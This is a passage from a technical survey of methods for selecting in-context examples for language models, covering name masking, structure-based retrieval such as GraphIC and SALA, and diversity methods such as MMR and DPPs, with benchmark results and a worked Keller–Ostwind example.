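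The same is true of entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. CBR-to-SQL does this when it inserts values into a query. Nguyen and colleagues examined questions that it got wrong but plain search got right. One asked about "guillain barre syndrome", which the database contained both with and without a hyphen. CBR-to-SQL chose the wrong form, while plain search found an example with the right one. Another question used the abbreviation "csf" for cerebrospinal fluid. CBR-to-SQL's lookup returned the wrong entry, "Glucose, CSF", but the system with plain search found the correct value. A shared name can therefore help, but these cases don't show how often, because the researchers looked only at questions of this kind.

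HARE includes 160 requests that are worded differently from an earlier request but have exactly the same correct query, so the best example usually has the same names. On these requests, DAIL-SQL scored 75.6 per cent with GLM-5.3-Flash, and A-MEM scored 81.2 per cent. With Gemini 4 Argon, the scores were 94.4 and 96.9 per cent. DAIL-SQL's masking could explain the gap, because it makes the right earlier question look like others with the same structure, but the two systems also differ in how they store and select examples.

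A system can search both masked and unmasked questions. Nguyen and colleagues added a BM25 search of the unmasked questions to CBR-to-SQL and merged the two rankings. On EHRSQL, execution accuracy rose from 89.5 to 90.9 per cent, and the share of queries that exactly matched the correct SQL rose from 72.9 to 77.5 per cent. BM25 matches all words, so the names may not explain the whole gain.

They merged the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores an example by adding 1 / (c + rank) for each ranking, where c is a constant, often 60. In Keller's case, A is first in the plain ranking and third in the masked one, and C is the reverse. Both score 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.0323, while B and D both score about 0.0318. The merged search would therefore return A and C, which brings back an example with the same names and the wrong label. Lee and colleagues kept the rankings separate for some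 prompts and mixed them in others. They generated 20 candidate queries from each of five prompts and had GPT-4 choose among the best ones, which is much more expensive than a single search.

An operator should generally mask a name if replacing it would leave the correct answer the same, apart from any mention of the name. Keller's query meets this test, and so does a database question whose names match the stored values exactly. Entity linking does not, because a new name needs a different entry, which the system cannot find by copying. If a task needs both the right structure and the right entry, the system can use masked search for the structure and a separate lookup for the names, as CBR-to-SQL does.

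To check whether masking helps, the operator can run labelled queries through both the masked and unmasked searches and count how many of the returned examples have the same label as their query. Masking improves the selection only if the new examples match the query's label more often than the same-name examples they replace.

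## Searching by structure instead of wording

Even a masked search can match on incidental words. Structural search replaces the whole text with a representation of its structure, then ranks the stored examples by how similar their representations are to the query's. One such representation, DAIL-SQL's query skeleton, is easy to extract because SQL has a fixed set of keywords. Extracting the structure of ordinary sentences and solutions requires a parser or a language model.

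### Describing the required skill

The simplest method asks a language model to describe, in plain words, what each question requires. An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, call this Skill-KNN. It has three steps:

1. A person writes descriptions for 16 stored questions.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo uses these as a guide to describe every other stored question and each new query.
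3. An ordinary embedding model embeds the descriptions, and the retriever returns the examples with the most similar ones.

For instance, "Show all majors" is described as selecting distinct values in a column. This description omits the word "majors", just as it would omit a name.

On the text-to-SQL benchmark Spider, GPT-4's execution accuracy with four examples was 76.1 per cent when they were chosen at random, 76.7 per cent when chosen by plain question similarity and 81.3 per cent when chosen by Skill-KNN. Both searches used the same embedding model, so the gain did not come from a better one. Some of it may have come from the list of tables and columns, which the model that wrote Skill-KNN's descriptions read but the plain search did not use.

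A description of Keller's query might read "identify a sale of ownership by the first entity", which would match example C. But writing that description almost answers the question. If the model writing the description mistook the sale for a founding, the search would return example A and reinforce the mistake.

### Graphs of sentence meaning

In relation extraction, the structure is the connection that the sentence makes between two entities. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation that turns a sentence into a graph, with nodes for events and things and labelled edges for their roles. Han, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *AMR-RE*, use it to choose examples:

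1. A parser converts each sentence into an AMR graph.
2. The method finds the shortest path between the two entities in the graph.
3. A neural network for graphs embeds the nodes on this path and combines them into one vector.
4. The retriever returns the examples with the nearest vectors.

In simplified form, the paths for Keller's case would be:

- **Query:** Keller – sell – share – Ostwind
- **Example A:** Keller – found – Ostwind
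- **Example C:** Osei – sell – stake – Lumen

The middle of the query's path matches C. The edge labels also record who sold the shares and who received them, so the graph could distinguish the queries about Keller and Brandt, which masking made identical.

Han and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 and ten examples on four datasets. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for retrievers trained without relation labels.

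| Examples chosen by | SemEval | TB-Dense | SciERC | ACE05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.8 | 22.0 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| Sentence embedding | 77.6 | 28.7 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| Embedding that includes the entity pair | 80.3 | 31.2 | 26.2 | 13.1 |
| AMR-RE | 84.7 | 38.2 | 27.9 | 15.0 |

Part of this lead comes from first training the graph network on unlabelled sentences from the same dataset. Without that step, its score on SemEval fell to 81.7, which cut its lead over the third row from 4.4 points to 1.4. On SciERC, its score fell to 26.0, slightly below the third row. The published scores are also the best of four versions of the method for each dataset. When both retrievers learned from relation labels, AMR-RE beat GPT-RE by 0.5 to 4.0 points on three datasets and lost by 0.7 on ACE05.

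AMR-RE keeps the entity names in the vector because the two entities are the ends of the path. On a short path like example A's, they are two of the three nodes. In one published case, the method matched "protocol" with "contract" and "negotiations" with "talks", so the meaning of the entities influences the ranking. This helps when the entity type is evidence for the relation, but examples A and B could still rank higher because of their shared names.

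A less demanding approach describes only a few surface features of the sentence. *Counterfactual-based Cognitive Alignment In-Context Learning for Relation Extraction* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced CCA, which first enlarges the example pool with altered copies meant to keep the same relation. It replaces entities with related ones from the dictionary WordNet, uses a language model to elaborate the context, and rewords sentences by masking and refilling words. It then writes a short text for each example giving the sentence's length, the distance between the entities, and the entities' parts of speech. The retriever compares embeddings of both this text and the sentence.

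The table shows F1 scores in per cent for LLaMA2-7B in the ten-example setting.

| Examples chosen by | SemEval | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.1 | 23.7 |
| Sentence embedding | 59.3 | 28.6 |
| Surface features | 56.3 | 26.1 |
| Sentence embedding, enlarged pool | 61.3 | 31.4 |
| Both, enlarged pool (CCA) | 62.8 | 32.0 |

The surface features alone did worse than the sentence embedding, and adding them to it raised the score by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. They would not help with Keller's query, since the entities are proper nouns in all four examples and none of the features separates "sold" from "founded". The enlarged pool contributed more. Leaving out the replaced entities lowered CCA's score by 0.7 points on SemEval and 2.6 on TACRED, so examples with different names for the same relation seem to be useful. WordNet would have few substitutes for names like Keller and Ostwind,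 but an operator could supply a list of them.

### Comparing the steps of a solution

In a math problem, the structure is the calculation. *GraphIC* (Fu, Wang and colleagues) illustrates this with a problem about Marissa, who is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour for the whole hike. The question is how fast she must walk the rest of the trail.

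| Problem | Retrieved by | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Marissa's speed for the rest of the trail | (the query) | (12 − 4 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 6 |
| Time for a 12-mile hike and the return | Text similarity | 12/4 + 12/6 = 5 |
| Total distance of a relay race | Text similarity | 2×3 + 0.5×6 + 2×4 = 17 |
| Envelopes to stuff per hour to finish on time | Graph similarity | (1,500 − 135 − 141) / (8 − 2) = 204 |
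| Price of each remaining toy | Graph similarity | (52 − 12) / (9 − 1) = 5 |

The problems about envelopes and toys have the same structure as Marissa's, since each is solved by subtracting what is already accounted for and then dividing by what remains. With these examples, the model answered 6. With the examples about hiking and running, it counted three hours already walked and concluded that no time was left. The people have different names in all five problems, so this case shows the effect of a shared subject and only indirectly supports a claim about names.

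GraphIC finds such matches as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each stored solution as a list of operations and their inputs.
2. A program turns the list into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use its result, and removes the numbers.
3. For a new query, the model first writes a draft solution, which goes through the same two steps.
4. The retriever measures how well the order of operations in each stored graph fits the query's graph, and returns the best matches.

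The measure in step 4 uses an embedding xᵢ of the operation at each step i, and the sum zᵢ of the embeddings of the steps that feed into it. In its simplest form, the fit between a matrix W and a graph G is

A(W; G) = Σ zᵢᵀ W xᵢ

For each stored example, GraphIC finds the W of length 1 that best fits the example's own graph. It then scores the example by how well that W fits the query's graph. Suppose "add" is (1, 0), "multiply" is (0, 1), and a stored solution adds and then multiplies. Its W has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. The example scores 1 for a query that also adds and then multiplies, and 0 for one that multiplies and then adds. The full version also passes on information from earlier steps and restricts W to a form that is quicker to compute.

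Fu and colleagues compared GraphIC with ten other methods on two models, using eight examples per prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent, including results for partial versions of GraphIC. GSM8K and AQUA test mathematics, MBPP tests programming and ProofWriter tests logic.

| Examples chosen by | GSM8K | AQUA | MBPP | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.9 | 53.2 | 57.7 | 76.1 |
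| Embedding of the question | 74.2 | 50.4 | 60.8 | 73.8 |
| Embedding of the operation list | 78.3 | 50.8 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Graph with cosine similarity | 78.5 | 54.7 | 60.4 | 83.5 |
| GraphIC | 80.0 | 57.5 | 61.6 | 84.3 |

Choosing examples by question similarity did worse than choosing them at random on three of the four tasks. On GSM8K and ProofWriter, most of GraphIC's gain over question similarity came from rewriting the solution as a list of operations, before any graph comparison. The graph comparison mattered most on AQUA. GraphIC beat random choice by only 1.1 points on GSM8K, and three other methods did better than GraphIC on MBPP. With GPT-4o-mini, GraphIC averaged 78.3 per cent, compared with 75.5 for random choice and 77.1 for the best rival, a trained retriever.

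Skill-KNN, another of the competing methods, averaged slightly below random choice on both models, so the gains that An and colleagues found in text-to-SQL did not extend to these tasks.

*SALA* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares questions by their sequences of operations and doesn't need a draft solution. It starts with 13 general operations, such as selecting a set or doing arithmetic. A language model reads the stored questions and proposes more operations where these are insufficient, such as "modulo" for remainders. After removing duplicates, the method converts each question into an ordered list of operations. To compare two questions, the retriever embeds a description of each operation and aligns the two lists with dynamic time warping, which keeps the order of steps but lets one step match several.

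If d is the average distance between matched operations along the best alignment, the score is

similarity = 1 / (1 + min(d, 1))

A query that needs the steps "select, arithmetic, modulo" would perfectly match an example that needs "select, arithmetic, arithmetic, modulo", because the query's arithmetic step can align with both of the example's. The distance would be 0 and the score would be 1. An average distance of 0.5 would give a score of 0.67.

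Ji and colleagues tested SALA on two sets of mathematics problems, one set of common-sense questions, and one set of questions that need several facts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. PSL is an earlier method that uses only the 13 general operations and requires exact matches.

| Model | Random | Question embedding | PSL | SALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
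| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.4 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 91.4 |

The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, suggests that choosing examples by structure still helps stronger models, although on GSM8K this method beat question embeddings by only 0.2 points. SALA and the question search both used BERT embeddings, so the gain came from differences in what they embedded and how they matched it.

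Exact matching can miss important differences. In one case, the stored example with the longest exact match shared six of the query's seven operations, but it subtracted a discount where the query added insurance. SALA instead chose an example with a percentage increase. When Ji and colleagues removed both the new operations and the flexible alignment, average accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent for Llama and 82.3 for Qwen, about the same as with question embeddings, so a structural representation that is too rigid may not help.

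### Adding syntax to the retriever

The methods described so far extract a structure for each new query. *STARE at the Structure* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the retriever to recognise structure from the question alone. The method, STARE, is designed for semantic parsing, or translating a sentence into a formal command or database query.

Training uses the stored answers. For each one, STARE collects other answers that contain similar elements, converts them into trees, and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one tree into another. The structural similarity of trees p and q is

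sim(p, q) = 1 − changes(p, q) / max(size of p, size of q)

If two trees have 10 and 8 nodes and differ by 3 changes, their similarity is 0.7. BERT then learns to place a question close to the one whose answer has the most similar tree, and far from questions with similar content but different trees.

The second part of STARE adds a fixed vector to BERT's internal representation of every word. To find this vector, Li and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from BERT's middle layers, and take the main direction the classifier relies on. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's outputs that exactly matched the correct output. MTOP, SMCalFlow and TreeDST contain requests to digital assistants.

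| Retriever | MTOP | SMCalFlow | TreeDST | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 53.3 | 73.2 | 45.4 | 58.4 |
| Plain BERT with the vector | 58.7 | 73.9 | 46.1 | 61.1 |
| Trained on structure, no vector | 57.5 | 71.6 | 43.8 | 60.7 |
| STARE (both) | 59.4 | 74.8 | 45.5 | 65.4 |

STARE matched or beat the other published methods in every setting except SMCalFlow with DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 61.9 per cent and the best rival scored 63.7. But it is unclear how much of this performance comes from structure. Across all models and tasks, plain BERT with the vector beat the retriever trained on structure in 7 of 12 comparisons. The vector is the same for every sentence, so it carries no information about any particular sentence's structure. It may make BERT more sensitive to grammar or improve the embeddings in some other way. Adding a random vector of the same length would help distinguish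 these explanations.

### Examples from another domain

If an example is useful because of its structure, examples about a completely different subject should also help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* by taking examples from one reasoning benchmark and questions from another. These examples should share few names with the questions, so name matches are unlikely to explain any gain.

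The results depended strongly on model size. On a set of deduction puzzles, examples of formal proofs chosen by embedding similarity raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B by 12.3 points over a prompt with no examples. The same method raised the 4B version's accuracy by 0.3 points, and examples chosen by BM25 lowered it by 19.3 points. Liu and colleagues describe an "absorption threshold" above which a model benefits from such examples. It depends mainly on model size rather than the number of examples. Where the examples helped, the 27B model kept improving as more were added, but the smaller models often gained less or got worse.

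They attribute the gains to repaired reasoning. In one case, the model skipped a step when it had no examples and included it after seeing a proof with a compatible chain of steps. They also took the questions whose answers the examples had corrected, grouped them by the shape of their reasoning, and found that the success of these corrections varied with the shape and the retriever. However, most retrieved examples had the same shape, and the comparison was with no examples, so any worked solution might have prompted the model to reason more carefully. A stronger test would compare examples from the same outside domain with matching and non-matching structures.

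### Choosing examples by their measured effect

Another approach avoids defining structure altogether and measures which examples lead to success. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, tried this with a robot-control model in simulation. The model receives camera images and an instruction, along with frames from past demonstrations of the task. For each task, they had 20 demonstrations and chose among them as follows:

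1. Draw 60 random sets of five demonstrations.
2. Run the task ten times with each set and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a regression that predicts a set's success rate from the demonstrations in it, which gives each demonstration a score.
4. Use the five demonstrations with the highest scores.

They then tested the chosen sets from new starting positions, with 760 runs across 19 tasks. The robot succeeded in 66.4 per cent of runs with the highest-scoring demonstrations, 55.7 per cent with those most similar to the starting scene, 55.5 per cent with random ones, and 43.8 per cent with the lowest-scoring ones.

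The scoring took 600 runs per task. A simpler search tried ten random sets ten times each, kept the best, and achieved about two-thirds of the gain with 100 runs. The advantage disappeared when the sets contained ten of the 20 demonstrations, because the best and worst sets then shared much of the middle of the ranking.

The procedure should transfer easily to text, with a labelled query for each run and a correct answer as success. The numbers probably won't, because the similarity was between images, only one version of the model could be tested, and every demonstration already showed the right task. A text pool usually mixes many kinds of question, and choosing by similarity often beats choosing at random in such a pool, as KATE did. Li and colleagues also mixed demonstrations from pairs of tasks. Choosing by similarity always found the right task when the scenes looked different, but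 did no better than chance when the two tasks shared a scene. Keller's query resembles the shared-scene case, with shared names instead of a shared scene.

But a single score per example would not solve Keller's problem. Example A helps with a query about who founded a company and hurts on one about a sale, so its average effect is a poor guide to either. EPR, the trained retriever described earlier, instead predicts how useful an example will be for each query.

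### Costs and failures

Structural methods differ in how much work they add to each query and in whether names can still affect the ranking.

| Method | Extra work for each query | Can names still affect the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-KNN | One or more model calls (five in the main tests) | If the description repeats them |
| AMR-RE | Sentence parsing and graph embedding | Yes |
| CCA | Part-of-speech tagging and a second embedding | Yes |
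| GraphIC | A draft solution and its conversion to a graph | Little in mathematics, more in logic |
| SALA | One model call to list the operations | Only if they change the list |
| STARE | Almost none | Yes |

Whether GraphIC's graphs can include names depends on the task. Their nodes contain operations in mathematics but intermediate conclusions in logic, and those conclusions can include names. The *GraphIC* preprint (2024) notes that the added model calls make retrieval slower than embedding search and the method may work less well outside multi-step reasoning. For a task like Keller's, where one sentence determines the label, a short description or a parse is probably enough.

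GraphIC relies on a draft solution that may be wrong. Fu and colleagues argue that this does little harm because a wrong solution usually contains some of the right steps. This is plausible for arithmetic mistakes. But if the draft for Marissa's problem calculated a distance, the search would favour examples with distance calculations, and the final answer could repeat the error. An operator can check for this by comparing the examples retrieved for correct and incorrect drafts on a set of solved questions.

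AMR parsers work well mainly in English, which is why Han and colleagues tested only English datasets. A parser that attaches "Ostwind" to the wrong verb gives the wrong path, and the retriever can't detect the error. Ji and colleagues warn that SALA's lists of operations can vary with the model and prompt that produce them. An operator who changes either should therefore reprocess the whole example pool, or new queries and stored examples may get different lists for the same structure.

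Replacing a question with its structure removes its topic and phrasing as well as its names, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the method works by ignoring names, even when the embedding model stays the same. No published test of these six methods seems to change the names alone. An operator can run one using the same name swap that reveals a masker's errors. If the swap doesn't change the ranking of examples, but accuracy is no better than with random examples, the method ignores the swapped name but hasn't captured a structure that helps the model.

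## Choosing a varied set of examples

Masking and structural search change how a system scores each example. A system can also keep its scores and change how it chooses a set of examples. Top-k selection considers each example separately, so it can fill a prompt with near-copies, as it did with examples A and B for Keller's query. Diversity methods also compare the candidates with one another and favour a varied set.

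### Why variety could help

When every example about Ostwind in the prompt has the same label, the name predicts that label as well as the wording does, and the model may rely on either. Varied examples can separate the two. If "Keller founded Ostwind" and "Osei founded Lumen" have the same label, that suggests the label depends on "founded" rather than on the names. Adding "Keller gave up Ostwind", which has a different label, means that the names Keller and Ostwind no longer predict the label.

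Examples A and B have the same names and already have different labels, but neither label is right for the query, and neither sentence describes a sale. Choosing varied examples helps with Keller's query only if one of them has the right structure, as C does.

A varied set also spreads the risk of a bad choice. If the retrieved examples are nearly identical and one is useless, the others probably are too. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, call this a "hit or miss" scenario.

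### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known diversity method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998 for reordering search results. It starts with the example most similar to the query. At each later step, it adds the candidate d with the highest value of

MMR(d) = λ sim(q, d) − (1 − λ) max sim(d, s)

where q is the query and the maximum runs over the examples s that it has already chosen. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the penalty disappears and MMR becomes top-k selection.

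For Keller's query, MMR selects example A first. Suppose A's similarity is 0.92 to B, 0.45 to C and 0.40 to D (invented figures, like the earlier ones). With λ = 0.5, the remaining candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.44 − 0.46 = −0.02 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.37 − 0.225 = 0.145 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |

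MMR therefore chooses C, which has the right label. If λ is above about 0.77, however, the penalty is too weak and B scores highest again.

MMR's first step considers only similarity to the query, so example A stays in the prompt. If the system sorts its examples by ascending similarity, A still comes directly before the query, and the copying effect can lead the model to answer founder_of. With masked similarities, MMR would pick C first instead.

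Once the set has more than one example, a small change to the penalty can change which example is added next. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) uses the average similarity to the chosen examples instead of the maximum. Suppose the prompt has room for a third example, and C's similarity is 0.43 to B and 0.50 to D. With the maximum, D scores 0.05 and B still scores −0.02, so D is added. With the average, B scores about 0.10 and D about 0.08, so B is added, because its lower similarity to C offsets its high similarity to A. The maximum is therefore better at keeping out a second example with the same names.

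### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) gives a score to a whole set of examples. In a common version, which Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, tested, each pair of examples i and j has an entry in a matrix L:

L(i, j) = sᵢ cᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the similarity of example i to the query, and cᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two examples. A set's probability is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it. For two examples, that determinant is

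sᵢ² sⱼ² (1 − cᵢⱼ²)

The first two factors increase with similarity to the query, while the bracket approaches zero as the examples become more alike. With the figures above, A and B together score 0.10, A and D score 0.24, and A and C score 0.35.

Finding the best set of k examples is NP-hard (Contal and McGoldrick, 2024, *RAGSys*), so no known method does it quickly for every large pool. Systems therefore build the set greedily, adding whichever example increases the determinant most. For Keller's query, this again selects A and then C. The version above has no equivalent of λ, so an operator cannot reduce the diversity when it does harm.

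Some systems use a DPP to choose a single set of examples for all queries. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind. A fixed set prevents retrieval by shared names because the names in the query don't affect which examples are chosen. However, the system also can't retrieve an example of a sale when the query describes one.

### Clustering and coverage

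Clustering divides the pool into groups and takes an example from each. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the embeddings, assigns every example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The system then takes the example closest to each centre.

Choosing one example per group can vary the names or the relations, depending on how the embedding model arranges the pool. If sentences about Ostwind form a group, Ostwind appears in only one example in the prompt. If the groups follow the relations instead, the prompt gets one founding, one sale and so on, regardless of who is involved. An operator can find out which is the case by reading a few examples from each group.

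Coverage selection starts from what the set should contain and adds the example that supplies most of what is missing. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, apply this to topics with a method called TopicK. A small neural network estimates how much the query needs each topic t and how much each example covers it. The method also estimates how well the language model already answers questions on the topic without examples. An example's score is

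score(q, d) = Σ need(q, t) × cover(d, t) / knowledge(t)

If a query needs two topics equally, and the model is 90 per cent accurate on one and 45 per cent on the other, TopicK gives coverage of the second twice as much weight. After choosing each example, it counts only the coverage that another example would add. The full score also includes ordinary similarity.

Kweon and colleagues tested TopicK on six question-answering and inference datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 71.3 per cent with random examples, 77.8 with top-k selection, 78.4 with a trained DPP and 80.2 with TopicK. Most of the gain over random choice came from similarity, and variety added a smaller amount.

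*UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by counting clusters. It adds a bonus to the score that another selector, such as a DPP, gives a set. The bonus is the number of clusters in the set plus an estimate of how many new ones further sampling would reveal. The estimate comes from a formula ecologists use for unseen species. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of clusters that occur once in the set, minus the number that occur twice, plus the number that occur three times, and so on. Four examples from four different clusters would get a bonus of 4 + 4 = 8. If two of the four came from the same cluster, the bonus would be 3 + (2 − 1) = 4.

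This bonus raised accuracy by up to 6.2 points for a method that uses one set for all queries, but usually by much less for methods that choose a set for each query. A larger gain of 12.5 points, on a task about tracking shuffled objects, amounts to only five of the 40 test questions.

### Misleading by similarity

In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made an early argument for variety. To avoid having people write worked solutions, they had GPT-3 solve some questions itself and used its solutions, including incorrect ones, as examples. For each of 600 arithmetic questions, they selected other questions from the same set, either by similarity or at random. Accuracy was 82.8 per cent with similar examples and 86.2 per cent with random ones.

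The difference was larger on the 128 questions that the model had got wrong without examples. It still got 46.9 per cent of them wrong with similar examples, compared with 25.8 per cent with random ones. Zhang and colleagues called this "misleading by similarity". In one question, the model had to work out how long a chef would need to cook the rest of his potatoes. The similar examples were the same problem with different numbers, but their solutions gave the time for all the potatoes. The model repeated this mistake with the similar examples but answered correctly with random ones.

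The harm seems to have come from mistakes in the solutions. On two other datasets, Zhang and colleagues used solutions that people had checked or written, and similar examples scored higher than random ones, with 48.0 per cent against 47.6 on one dataset and 39.7 per cent against 36.2 on the other. The result is most relevant to pools that contain a model's own output, such as an agent's stored runs. It is less relevant to Keller's pool, where every example has the correct label for its own sentence.

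Auto-CoT divides the questions into clusters and takes one example from each, favouring short questions and solutions. In one of eight clusters of arithmetic questions, the model's error rate was 52.3 per cent. A similarity search can fill the whole prompt from such a cluster, whereas Auto-CoT takes only one example. On ten benchmarks, Auto-CoT matched or beat examples written by hand.

Later work found two weaknesses. *CDW-CoT* (2025) objects that Auto-CoT gives every query the same prompt. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) tested k-means on school maths problems and found that most of the chosen examples needed three or four steps. The examples came from clusters that differed in meaning, but they left out the harder problems.

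### Two broader tests from 2025

Kapuriya and colleagues tested MMR on four classification tasks with three language models and two measures of similarity, 24 comparisons in all. In each, they retrieved three times as many examples as needed and used MMR to choose among them. MMR beat selection by similarity alone in 15 comparisons, tied in two and lost in seven. The relative change in F1 ranged from −4.2 to +9.7 per cent.

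The largest rise is hard to interpret because it comes from comparing ten varied examples with a single similar one. Kapuriya and colleagues chose the best number of examples for each method separately. Among comparisons that gave both methods the same number of examples, the largest gain was on a question-classification task, where Mistral's F1 rose from 0.878 to 0.907 with seven examples. In another comparison, MMR did 2.7 per cent better with only one example, although both methods should then choose the same one. Differences of that size may therefore have nothing to do with diversity.

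In 13 of the 24 comparisons, the best setting also gave diversity little weight, with λ at 0.8 or 0.9. At those values, MMR would choose A and B from Keller's pool. An operator who tunes λ for average accuracy could easily choose a setting that does nothing about shared names.

Xiao and colleagues compared four ways to choose examples on several kinds of task. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's percentage accuracy with four examples. SST-2 tests sentiment, GSM8K tests mathematics and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. In GeoQuery, the model has to turn questions about US geography into database queries.

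| Examples chosen by | SST-2 | GSM8K | SQuAD | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 91.3 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 12.5 |
| Similarity (top-k) | 94.1 | 82.0 | 73.5 | 62.8 |
| Similarity within a varied subset of 100 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 33.8 |
| Similarity with a diversity penalty | 92.8 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that choosing similar examples works best for simple tasks and that harder tasks benefit from variety. The evidence is uneven. On GeoQuery, the penalty raised accuracy by about 8 points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 11 for Mistral. On reading comprehension, the penalty did not help Llama, and random choice did best. They suggest that Llama could already read and mainly needed to see the required answer format, since a single random example raised its score from 42.3 to 68.6 per cent. The four results for mathematics differ by at most half a point.

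GeoQuery questions often name states, cities and rivers, so part of the gain there could come from dropping examples that matched the query only by name. The penalty also removes repeated wording and query shapes, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Variety also helped when the examples and queries came from different sources. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, top-k selection worked best when the examples were also film reviews, but similarity with a penalty worked better when the examples were shopping reviews.

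### A middle course in relation extraction

*Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) studies the task closest to Keller's. The system starts with one labelled sentence for each of five relations and asks the model about each relation separately, checking whether a new sentence states it. Of the new sentences, 97 per cent state none of the five. Chakma and colleagues tried several ways to find more examples of each relation without human labelling. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, with four added examples.

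| Added examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 35.4 |
| Paraphrases of the labelled sentence | 13.5 | 31.2 |
| Closest sentences by whole-sentence embedding | 18.9 | 33.4 |
| Closest sentences by structure | 23.6 | 35.8 |
| Sentences from different clusters, by structure | 25.3 | 36.0 |
| New sentences written by the model | 25.4 | 38.7 |
| Mixture of written and structurally retrieved sentences | 26.6 | 39.4 |

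The paraphrases kept the two names from the labelled sentence, so the prompt repeated one pair of names with one label. Qwen3-4B found 8.6 per cent of the true relations when the prompt included the paraphrases, down from 17.8 per cent with the labelled sentence alone. The model may have treated the repeated names as part of the relation, but the paraphrases also kept much of the wording, which could also have caused the drop. Replacing only the names in the paraphrases would show whether the repeated names caused it.

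Clustering had the opposite effect. Compared with choosing the sentences closest in structure, it raised the share of true relations that Qwen3-14B found from 38.6 to 46.3 per cent, but lowered the share of its reported relations that were correct from 33.3 to 29.5 per cent. Nobody had checked the labels of the retrieved sentences, and the most varied ones sometimes no longer stated the relation.

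Chakma and colleagues think the mixture did best because it balanced the model-written sentences, which stayed close to the labelled one, with retrieved sentences, which added natural variety. However, none of these methods improved Gemma3-12B's performance over the single labelled example on either dataset, and several made it worse. A more capable model may need only a relation's description and one example, so an operator should test whether extra examples help before working on their variety.

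### When diversity loses the answer

Tests of document retrieval suggest the opposite. Brouillette and colleagues studied systems that fetch passages for a language model to use in answering a question. In their main test, on HotpotQA, each question needs two passages from different articles, and the system returns five from a pool of about 100. The table shows the percentage of needed passages that each method found and the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

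| Selection method | Needed passages found | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 78.7 | 50.8 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0 | 50.3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8 | 47.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6 | 41.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1 | 36.4 |
| Greedy DPP | 69.1 | 45.9 |
| Greatest spread, ignoring the query | 45.7 | 36.0 |

All of these diversity methods did worse than plain similarity, by 0.7 to 33.0 points of recall. Setting λ to 0.5, which gets example C selected in Keller's case, lowered recall by 20 points here.

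Much of this difference comes from how the retrieved text is used. A passage is useful for a fact it contains, which another passage usually cannot supply. One HotpotQA question needed the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on George V. Plain similarity found the Birthday Honours article, then filled the list with the honours of 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR with λ = 0.5 kept that article and added Edward VII and several people with little connection to the question, but it also missed George V. A solved example does not need to contain the answer. Example C does not mention Keller or Ostwind, yet it shows the model how to label a sale, and any other sale would do the same. Replacing a similar example with a different one is therefore less risky than replacing a passage.

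MMR also helps more when the pool contains near-duplicates. Brouillette and colleagues added copies of passages with their sentences reordered. With the largest number of copies, recall fell to 52.7 per cent under plain similarity, while tuned MMR reached 74.9 per cent. MMR began to help when somewhere between 0.12 and 0.30 per cent of all pairs in the pool were near-duplicates. A company's records may well pass that point, since they often contain many similar sentences about the same customer or supplier.

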